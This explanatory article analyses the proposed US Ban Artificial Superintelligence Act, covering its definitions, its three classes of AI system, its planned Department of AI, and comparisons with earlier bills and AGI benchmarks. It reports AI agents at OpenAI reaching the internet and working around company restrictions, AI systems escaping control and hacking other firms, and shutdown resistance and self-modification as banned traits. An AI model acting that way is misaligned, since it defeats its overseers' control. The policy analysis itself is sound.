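# How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence and which AI systems it covers

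## The bill and the three kinds of AI system it restricts

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, which is roughly AI that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work or that could take control away from humanity. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The Senate bill is S. 5493 (119th Congress). The bill would also outlaw a wider group of systems that show certain warning traits, pause work on the largest AI models, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Whether it would cover the models people already use depends largely on the provision.

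### From the announcement to the introduced text

On September 3, 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement included a one-page description by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (the "September 3 summary"). The full bill (the "introduced text") followed on September 23. The summary and the introduced text appear to word the definition of superintelligence differently, so it matters which one a critic or supporter is quoting.

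According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement.

To argue for the bill, its sponsors wrote in the September 3 announcement that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. In one episode, which came to light in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages while working around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also said the bill holds the companies to their own pledges. They quoted Meta's pledge to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if a technology advanced beyond the ability to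 operate it safely, and cited a similar one that Anthropic made in 2023.

That argument supports the bill's pause better than its permanent ban. The companies made conditional pledges to stop until their safeguards caught up, which is close to what the pause would require. None of the quoted pledges rules out ever building superintelligence, so the ban needs a separate justification. Sanders gave one in an interview with the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). He said a system smarter than human beings might act independently of human control.

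Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill when it came out. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Others who share the worry were more cautious about the bill. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, who credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach."

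### Models, products and computing power

The bill's classes make little sense without a few technical terms.

A *model* is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train a model by running it on large amounts of text and other data and adjusting the parameters when its predictions are wrong. ChatGPT is a *product*: the website and app through which people use OpenAI's models, along with instructions, filters, search and other features. OpenAI can replace the model without changing the product's name. Whether the bill would ban ChatGPT is therefore at least two questions, one about the product and one about the model it uses on a given day. The September 3 summary uses the word "system", which could mean the model alone or the model with everything built around it.

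A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that qualifies this year may no longer qualify next year, even if it hasn't changed.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For the language models in common use, engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data)

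A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion tokens of training data (10^13), the rule gives 6 × 10^24 operations, a little over half of the 10^25 at which the bill's pause reportedly begins. The figure measures the computation used to train a model and is only a rough guide to its ability, since better data or methods can get more out of the same number of operations.

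Developers can also change what a model does after its expensive initial training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost, for instance to make it better at medical questions or to stop it from refusing certain requests. *Scaffolding* is software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and the ability to work through a task in many steps, without changing its parameters. With scaffolding, a model that could only answer questions can run programs, read the results and try again. Both methods matter because the September 3 summary includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level as well as systems already there.

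The last term is *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. It usually means AI that roughly equals humans across most cognitive work, with superintelligence as the stage beyond. Roll Call makes the same distinction and calls both theoretical. But Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said three weeks earlier that Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Lawmakers don't clearly separate the two stages. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604 of 2025, concerns AGI's effects on national defense. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, it defines AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed" human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. That definition also covers superintelligence in the usual sense, because it includes AI that exceeds human intelligence across most tasks. A court would have to work from the wording of the statute, and neither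 label would help much.

### Two bans and a pause

The bill as introduced restricts three classes of AI system. Alina Maria Stan, a journalist at The Next Web, described the first and third, drawing on the bill and its official section-by-section summary (*Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, 2026). Del Schlangen quoted the provisions on the second in the libertarian magazine Reason in November.

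| Class | What puts a system in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | It beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| Systems with a precursor characteristic | It shows any one of the listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Ban |
| Advanced AI systems | Its training took 10^25 operations or more | Immediate pause, then federal approval |

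The second kind of system, one with a *precursor characteristic*, is the easiest to overlook and may be the most important. A precursor characteristic is a trait that, in the bill's words, "could lead to" superintelligence. The introduced text lists six such traits, beginning with the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and "deploy" includes use inside the company that built it.

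The September 3 summary and the introduced bill treat this class differently. In the summary, Sanders and Casar said the new agency would monitor and remove dangerous capabilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. A longer announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, issued the same day, said the bill would ban systems with such capabilities, as the introduced text does. In the coverage, Stan treated one of these capabilities, a system's ability to modify itself, as only a warning sign, but Roll Call reported that Casar had singled out the ban on systems with these capabilities as a feature of the bill. "Ban" is the safer reading because Casar's description matches the quoted provisions.

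The classes overlap but have different consequences. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. If the model shows none of the six traits, it is an advanced AI system, so the company must wait out the pause and then apply for approval. If tests show that the same model can automate AI research, the second ban applies, and approval as an advanced system would not exempt it. The trait test, as Reason describes it, has no size threshold, so a model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations could also be banned. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, because the pause has a size threshold, but it doesn't settle whether a small system with a listed trait would be banned.

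The three tests also differ in when a developer could know whether a system is forbidden. A company can estimate training compute before it starts training, from the planned size of the model and its data. But it can discover many of a model's abilities only by testing the model once it exists. If those tests show that the model is forbidden, the company has already developed and possesses it, and violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

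### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

A new cabinet-level department would do most of the practical work. In the September 3 version, the department was to enforce the ban, monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their existence, and supervise both the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice. According to the sponsors, the board would not license anything itself.

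The department would license advanced AI systems. Roll Call reported that the department would write the rules for development, and that firms would have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. According to Stan, any firm that builds or sells advanced AI would also need a charter from the department.

The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement. Under the bill, the pause would start immediately, with or without an agreement. According to Stan, it would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

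The pause ends when a condition is met, not on a set date, so whoever controls appointments and budgets determines how long it lasts. An administration that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one that disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and write lenient rules. Neither would affect the two bans, which remain in force after the department opens.

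### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill remains a proposal. A new Senate bill usually goes to a committee first. To become law, it must pass both chambers and then be signed by the president or survive a veto. The Associated Press judged in September that this bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. In the week of the bill's introduction, President Donald Trump repeated his opposition at the United Nations to any "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI development as a race that the United States was winning.

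The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sanders and Casar can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it would get a new number and start over. They could also rewrite it, so criticism of the present wording may still affect the next version.

Casar has already suggested a narrower bill. In early November the congressman posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The day before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research and development. In a podcast interview released on November 11, which Reason quoted, Casar said that a "skinny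 bill" against unchecked recursive self-improvement would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes.

When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Schlangen objected in Reason that the larger bill contains little that could be reused, because it mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the first precursor characteristic, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. But recursive self-improvement is a process in which each of several generations of systems builds the next, whereas a single system can have the precursor characteristic even if nobody ever uses it to build a successor. A skinny bill that copied the characteristic would therefore ban systems that have never improved themselves, while one aimed at the process would need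 a definition that the sponsors have not yet written.

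## The wording of the definition and where it came from

The bill defines artificial superintelligence in two parts, a comparison with human cognitive performance (the *first prong*) and the ability to disempower humanity (the *second prong*). In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar join the two with "Or", so a system needs to meet only one. A system that performs worse than people at most tasks but could disempower humanity would count as superintelligence under the bill, as would one that outperforms people at almost everything but could not disempower humanity.

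Three press accounts of the introduced text also treat the prongs as alternatives, but their wording differs from the summary's and from one another's. The accounts are *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), from the Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets; *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026); and a Roll Call report.

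### The two versions, phrase by phrase

| September 3 summary | Introduced text, as reported | Effect on the banned class |
|---|---|---|
| "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | Absent from all three reporters' definitions | Narrower, if the sponsors dropped it |
| "match or exceed" | "exceeds" (Cappelletti, Roll Call); "beats" (Stan) | Narrower |
| "human cognitive performance and capabilities" | "human cognitive ability" (Cappelletti); "human cognitive performance" (Stan) | Little or none |
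| "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains or tasks" (Stan) | Usually narrower |
| "the disempowerment of humanity" | "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (Cappelletti, Stan) | Slightly wider |
| "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | Absent from all three reporters' definitions | Narrower, if the sponsors dropped it |

These accounts are paraphrases, and the addition of "destruction" is the change they support best. Cappelletti's version of the second prong repeats the summary's phrase "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" exactly, which suggests that he was working closely from the bill. But it has "destruction or disempowerment" where the summary has only "disempowerment," and reporters who condense a text don't usually add nouns to it. Stan also uses both words, and Roll Call's shorter version refers to AI capable of destroying humanity.

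Only Stan reports the phrase "most domains or tasks." Cappelletti's version of the definition leaves out how broad a system's abilities must be, and Roll Call's includes only "across domains." Still, the phrase looks more like statutory language than a journalist's paraphrase, and an earlier Senate bill contains the same words.

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" is less certain than it looks, even though all three accounts report it, because a reporter could easily have shortened the phrase. The sponsors had already done much the same. On September 3, the day they released a summary that defined superintelligence using "match or exceed," Sanders's office said in a statement that the bill would outlaw systems that "surpass human intelligence." Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quoted the statement.

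The reporting also doesn't show whether the bill kept the modification clause and the clause about the US government. A journalist summarizing the definition in one sentence would probably leave out both, even if they were in the bill.

### How much each change matters

Suppose all mental work consisted of 100 tasks, and everyone agreed on how to score a machine against a human at each one. Nobody has such a list, which is itself a problem for the first prong. Suppose also that a model beats humans at 40 of the tasks, equals them at 30 and does worse at the other 30.

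Whether the bill bans this model depends on whether the definition says "match or exceed" or only "exceed." The summary's wording counts the 70 tasks at which the model matches or exceeds humans. If those tasks are reasonably varied, they are a broad range, and the bill bans the model. If the test is instead whether the model exceeds humans at most tasks, the first prong doesn't cover it, because it exceeds them at only 40. If the introduced text says "most" but keeps "match or exceed," the ban applies again, because 70 is more than half of the tasks.

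The verb also determines whether the first prong bans artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) described AGI as a system "about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains" in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The summary's minimum, a system that matches humans across a broad range of domains, is nearly the same. So the permanent ban that the sponsors proposed on September 3 on what they called superintelligence began at AGI.

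There is a case for starting the ban at machines that "match" people. A machine that only equals a good human researcher still has advantages no researcher has, because its owner can run thousands of copies day and night and the copies can share what they learn. A limit at the human level also leaves some margin for models that turn out more capable than their developers expected. But these are arguments for a different law. OpenAI's stated mission is to build AGI that benefits everyone, and a statute that permanently made the attempt a crime would go much further than its title suggests. The sponsors' public case for the bill relied on machines that surpass people, so "exceeds" fits that case better, and starting the ban at "match" would need a separate argument.

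Replacing "a broad range" with "most" usually narrows the class too. "Most" requires more than half, while "a broad range" sets no number, so 30 of the 100 tasks might be enough if they were spread over law, medicine, engineering and teaching. But "most" can also cover systems that "a broad range" leaves out. A model that beat humans at 55 of the 100 tasks, with all 55 in programming and mathematics, would exceed them at most tasks but not across a broad range. The phrase "domains or tasks" adds to the uncertainty, since that model would exceed humans in most tasks but not in most domains.

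Adding the word "destruction" extends the definition to few new systems, because any system able to destroy humanity could presumably also disempower it. The word mainly keeps a company from arguing that its system could at worst kill people, and that killing people is not the same as taking power from them.

The clause about the US government may have more legal effect, because it stretches the general rule it is supposed to illustrate. American courts usually read "including" as introducing examples, so deleting an example should leave the rule unchanged. But the government of one country is not humanity, and "undermining" a government is much less than overthrowing it. With the clause in place, a prosecutor could argue that a system able to undermine the US government is by definition able to disempower humanity. Without it, the prosecutor would have to show a threat to people in general.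 In the statement that Gizmodo quoted, Sanders's office used a third wording, "the capacity to overthrow human governments," which refers to no particular country and leaves out undermining.

In the summary, the modification clause applies only to the first prong, so a model that someone could easily modify until it outperformed humans is already superintelligence. The second prong requires that systems "have" sufficient capabilities, so a model that someone could easily modify until it could disempower humanity does not yet qualify. This difference may be a drafting accident in a one-page document, since the second case is surely more alarming. If the introduced text has no modification clause, the first prong applies only to what a system can do without modification.

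A system meets the definition if it satisfies either prong, so narrowing one prong would exempt only the systems that don't satisfy the other. The separate ban on precursor characteristics limits the effect further. A model that falls outside the definition because it only equals humans could still be illegal if it shows one of the listed traits.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

Much of the first prong seems to come from an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. That bill would set up a federal testing program for advanced AI rather than ban anything outright. According to Legisletter's online summary, *S. 2938*, the program would include classified evaluations, third-party assessments and adversarial tests at least as tough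 as real-world *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Companies that deployed an advanced system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. For the most extreme cases, officials would prepare containment protocols and oversight options, up to nationalization.

The program would also assess the prospect of artificial superintelligence, so S. 2938 needs a definition of it. To qualify, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

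- it can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might escape human control.

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition, in S. 2938, covers only systems that combine autonomy, high performance and self-modification. The Sanders–Casar definition covers systems that have either high performance or the ability to disempower humanity. Both definitions include a dangerous ability, but S. 2938 makes it a requirement, which excludes high-performing systems that can't modify themselves. The Sanders–Casar bill makes it an alternative, which adds systems that perform too poorly to meet the performance condition.

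A model that answers questions better than experts in most fields, but stops after each answer and can't alter itself, would fail the Hawley–Blumenthal test on both autonomy and self-modification. The Sanders–Casar bill would classify it as superintelligence based on its abilities alone.

The two bills share so much wording that coincidence is unlikely. Both S. 2938 and the September 3 summary use the phrase "match or exceed," refer to human cognitive performance, and mention systems that can easily be modified to qualify. The summary differs from the older bill mainly in breadth, using "a broad range of" where S. 2938 uses "most." According to Stan, the introduced text returned to S. 2938's exact wording, "most domains or tasks."

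If the drafters returned to the Hawley–Blumenthal wording for breadth, they may well have kept its "match or exceed" and its modification clause. In that case, the reporters' "exceeds" would be shorthand, and the first prong would still ban the hypothetical model that beats humans at 40 tasks and equals them at 30. This is an inference from the bill's history, and three reporters wrote "exceeds" or "beats", which is evidence against it. Still, the inference is strong enough that the press reports alone don't settle whether "match" was removed.

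The Sanders–Casar bill also uses the third Hawley–Blumenthal characteristic, a system's ability to modify its own functions, which Roll Call lists among the bill's precursor characteristics. That ability alone is enough for a ban, even in a system that falls far short of human performance, whereas S. 2938 requires two other characteristics as well before a system counts as superintelligent.

The Sanders–Casar bill carries prison terms, yet it defines superintelligence more broadly than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. Hawley and Blumenthal could use a narrow definition because companies would have to put advanced systems through the testing program whether or not those systems were superintelligent, so a dangerous system that did not meet all three conditions would still be tested. A gap in the Sanders–Casar definition matters more, since a system that falls outside it escapes the permanent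 ban unless the precursor rule applies. A broad definition makes sense for that reason, but it also moves the risk of error onto developers, who could go to prison over a borderline case.

### Bostrom and the 2025 statement

Politicians use the word "superintelligence" to mean different things. Roll Call reported that in the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake." A ban on superintelligence in that sense would cover all AI.

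Researchers have mostly used "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense than the two Senate bills do, usually starting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, quotes a version that it dates to 1997: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." Both bills use Bostrom's vocabulary, including the phrase "cognitive performance," but lower each of the thresholds.

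The hypothetical model with 40 wins and 30 draws is nowhere near superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Neither is a model that narrowly beats humans at 60 tasks and loses at 40, because its margin is too small and it loses at far too many tasks. Yet that second model would meet even the narrowest reading of the bill's first prong. Bostrom used chess programs to illustrate the need for breadth. They play better than any human but are not superintelligent, because they can do nothing else. The bill's test requires only "most" tasks, so it could ban a system that is hopeless at almost half of the mental tasks people do.

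Even Bostrom changed the baseline in his work, from "the best human brains" to "humans." Sanders and Casar's summary compares systems with "human" performance without specifying whose. For many tasks, the leading specialist far outperforms an average adult, so the choice of baseline can matter more than any difference between the two versions of the bill.

Bostrom also left danger out of the definition. He examined whether a superintelligence would threaten people in the rest of the book, and a definition that included danger would have assumed the answer. Legislators, however, want to prevent a harm, and a definition based only on intelligence would miss a system of modest general ability that could cause it. This is a good reason to have a second prong, but also a reason to doubt that "superintelligence" is the right name for everything that prong covers.

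The best-known political call for a ban on developing superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The call itself doesn't define superintelligence, but a short preamble about the goals of leading AI companies describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." This standard is as demanding as Bostrom's on breadth, and "all humans" sets the baseline at the best person in every field. The preamble also lists human disempowerment among the concerns that such systems raise. Sanders and Casar made disempowerment one of two ways for a system to qualify as superintelligence.

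Sanders had already used the statement in explaining a bill he introduced in March. That explanation, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the statement's call for a prohibition and attributes it to the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders. The bill would stop new data center construction until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The explanation also quotes an older appeal for AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, for at least six months. A pause on large models and a prohibition on superintelligence are the two main elements of the bill that Sanders and Casar announced six months after the moratorium bill.

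The Sanders–Casar bill changes the statement's prohibition. The signers wanted it to last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely, and strong public support. The bill makes the ban permanent, with no such condition, and applies it at a lower level of ability. Someone could consistently sign the statement and oppose the bill, on the grounds that systems well short of outperforming everyone at everything don't warrant a permanent ban. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for some ban on superintelligence, but much weaker evidence of support for this definition.

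### The British bill

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. In the TIME article *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) connected it and the Sanders–Casar bill to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

Loss of control and superior performance are different properties. A system might outperform people at most tasks and still do as its operators ask, while a less capable one might copy itself onto other computers and resist removal. Only the second prong of the American definition comes close to the fear that Perrigo described, and it tests whether a system *could* disempower humanity, not whether anyone controls it. A common motive therefore doesn't show that the two bills would ban the same systems. Perrigo's article also appeared on September 8, when Sanders and Casar had published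 only their one-page summary, so any comparison with Sobel's bill from those weeks concerns the "match or exceed" version and not necessarily the one introduced on September 23.

The table sets both versions of the American definition beside S. 2938, Bostrom's two formulations and the 2025 statement.

| Definition | Human baseline | Breadth required | Danger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 summary (2026) | Match or exceed human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks | Ability to disempower humanity, as an alternative to performance |
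| Introduced text of S. 5493, as reported (2026) | Exceed human performance | Most domains or tasks | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity, as an alternative to performance |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (2025) | Match or exceed human performance | Most domains or tasks | Potential self-modification that might escape human control, required in addition to performance and long autonomous operation |
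| Bostrom (1997) | Much smarter than the best human brains | Practically every field | None |
| Bostrom (2014) | Greatly exceed humans | Virtually all domains of interest | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |

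## The first prong: performance compared with humans

The first prong compares an AI system's performance with that of humans. Neither the September 3 summary nor the reported wording of the introduced text specifies which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Whether the ban covers a particular system could therefore depend on how a court or the new department interprets the comparison.

A hypothetical system makes the gaps easier to see. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided mental ability into ten domains. Suppose testers compare a system with the median adult, the person in the middle of the ranking, in each one:

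- It does better in five domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and speed.
- It does equally well in two: working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and auditory processing.
- It does worse in three: visual processing, long-term memory storage (learning new things and keeping them) and long-term memory retrieval (recalling what it knows without making things up).

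In general knowledge and mathematics, the system also beats specialists.

| Test | Domains that pass | Does the first prong cover the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Match or exceed the median adult across a broad range (summary) | 7 of 10 | Arguably yes |
| Exceed the median adult in most domains (introduced text, as reported) | 5 of 10 | No |
| Exceed specialists in most domains | 2 of 10 | No |

Seven domains that include language, mathematics and hearing would be hard to call narrow. Under the reported wording of the introduced text, the system falls one domain short of the threshold, because five is exactly half and the text requires more than half.

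### Which humans, and by how much

The median adult is the easiest baseline to beat, because most people can't do most specialized tasks at all. The median American doesn't speak Hungarian, read X-rays or write software, so a system with a beginner's grasp of all three exceeds the median at each. A prosecutor could argue that such a system beats humans at most tasks even if no hospital or software company would use it.

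A baseline of trained professionals is much harder to beat, because the system would have to read X-rays better than radiologists do. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat average adults and experts as the two most obvious baselines. They recommend experts where safety is at stake, for example when judging how good a model is at the programming behind cyberattacks. Because no one is equally good at everything, they compare models with group averages. An expert baseline therefore describes a panel with a different specialist for each subject, which knows far more than any one person does.

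"Human" could also mean the best individual at each task, as in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, or an organization. Thousands of people work together to design an airliner, using computers and libraries. If their joint work counts as human performance, a system would have to outdo an aircraft manufacturer at designing aircraft. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, but they acknowledge that both models and people normally have tools.

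Without a qualifier, "human performance" most naturally means what people can typically do. But the word "superintelligence" in the title fits a comparison with experts much better, since few would use it for a system that only reads X-rays better than the average adult. The sponsors could resolve this by adding an adjective such as "typical" or "expert".

The size of the margin is open too. "Match" needs some tolerance, because two test scores are rarely identical, and "exceeds" has no minimum, so a lead of one point might be enough. Morris and colleagues measure the margin in standard deviations, a unit for how widely human scores spread around their average:

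z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They illustrate it with two tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20. That is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average (z = 1.99), which would put the model in about the top 3 percent of people if human scores follow a normal curve. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same model scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2 percent (z = −1.02). Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, beat that average with 75 percent (z = 0.47), but on a normal curve nearly a third of people would still score higher. The human baselines also differ. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME entrants as experts, so counting wins over "humans" across both tests would mix two groups.

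### What counts as a domain or a task

Showing that a system outperforms humans at "most" tasks requires a complete list of tasks, because nobody can tell whether it does so at more than half without knowing the total. The summary's phrase, "a broad range," is vaguer, but a prosecutor could prove it with less evidence, because it requires only a list of the tasks the system does well.

The available lists differ enormously in length. According to Morris and colleagues, psychologists' models of mental ability usually have ten to twenty top-level categories. The US government's occupational database has 232 work activities, and a European Commission list has about 14,000 skills. For a majority, a system needs six wins on a list of ten categories and just over 7,000 on the European list. The lists also favor different systems. A system that drafts documents superbly but can't remember yesterday's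 conversation loses a single category on the psychologists' list, but it could lose hundreds of skills on the European one because so many jobs depend on remembering.

A small change to the list of domains can affect whether the introduced text bans a system. The ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed by analyzing which test results tend to rise and fall together. *A Definition of AGI* treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two domains. An older list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), treats them as one. If they are merged in the hypothetical case, the system exceeds the median adult in five of nine domains, which is "most," and the text would ban it although only the classification of memory has changed.

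The word "cognitive" presumably leaves out lifting and carrying, but many jobs, such as surgery, combine mental and physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors." McGrew's list has 16 abilities, including smell, touch and coordination. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists six of them as missing from the ten-domain test. If all six counted and the hypothetical system had none of them, it would match or exceed the median adult in only 7 of 16 domains and exceed the median adult in 5, neither of which is a majority.

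*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score for generality in which sensory and motor ability makes up half of the total. A system with perfect reasoning and no senses or limbs would score 0.5 out of 1. This score makes sense for comparing a machine with a whole person, but it is poorly suited to interpreting the bill. The sponsors wrote "cognitive," and a system without a body can still be dangerous if it can persuade or pay people to act for it.

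### Speed, cost and teams of agents

Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the ten domains of mental ability. The reported wording of the bill is less clear about speed. The phrase in Stan's account, "human cognitive performance," could easily include it, since people who finish the same exam in half the time have performed better. Cappelletti's phrase, "human cognitive ability," suggests the quality of the answers more than speed.

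In the hypothetical case, the outcome depends on how speed counts. Suppose that in the two tied domains the system's answers are as good as the median adult's but take a tenth of the time. If speed counts in every domain, both ties become wins, and the system exceeds the median adult in seven of ten domains. If speed doesn't count at all, even as a domain of its own, the system wins four of nine.

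How well a system performs also depends on how much time it has. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that the best language models could earn gold medals at international mathematics and programming olympiads by working on the problems for hours. The same models might do much worse with one minute per problem. A fair comparison would have to set a time limit for both the humans and the AI, and probably a limit on computing power too.

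Cost is a weaker candidate. Most people wouldn't say that a system outperforms a good analyst because it writes mediocre reports for a few cents. Hendrycks and colleagues treat affordability as part of a separate concept, "Replacement AI," which does almost all tasks more effectively and cheaply than people and makes human labor obsolete. If a court counted cost, the ban on superintelligence would become closer to a ban on cheap automation, which the sponsors' warnings about losing control wouldn't support.

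The word "system" is also ambiguous, since it could cover a model's tools and even many models working together. The hypothetical system often gives false answers when recalling facts. With a search engine, it might recall facts better than the median adult, which would bring it to six wins and put it under the ban. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they hide a weakness in the model without fixing it. That gives a scientist good reason to test the model alone, but a safety regulator has less reason to, since the public encounters the model with its tools.

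Several models can also qualify together when none would alone. Suppose one model beats the median adult in three domains, another does so in three different ones, and a program sends each question to the better of the two. The combination beats the median adult in six of the ten domains. It seems reasonable to treat it as one system if a company sells it as one product. It is much less clear whether a thousand copies of one model that exchange messages, like the OpenAI agents that the sponsors described in their announcement, count as one system. If they do, it seems fair to compare them with a thousand cooperating people.

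The sponsors also don't specify how much help the system may have from its user. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how researchers judge claims about AGI, found the same gap in the ten-domain definition, which doesn't state whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids the problem by requiring long autonomous operation. The first prong has no such requirement, so performance in response to a user's instructions would presumably count.

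### Attempts to measure the comparison

"Levels of AGI," an early and influential paper published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, ranks AI by the share of people it outperforms. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as competent AGI, a system must reach the competent level at most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better at some. "Levels of AGI" places ChatGPT at the emerging level and reserves "artificial superintelligence" for general systems at the superhuman level.

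The bill does not specify which humans a system must be compared with, so "match or exceed human performance" could describe the competent level of the scale or even the emerging one, even though the sponsors' term, "superintelligence", belongs at the top. But "Levels of AGI" did not include a set of tests for placing a system on the scale.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) informally defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed" the range and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills. To test for this, Hendrycks and colleagues divided each of ten domains into narrower abilities and adapted tasks that psychologists use on people. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, includes deduction, planning a trip under constraints, and working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. Each domain counts for 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent signifies AGI.

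| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

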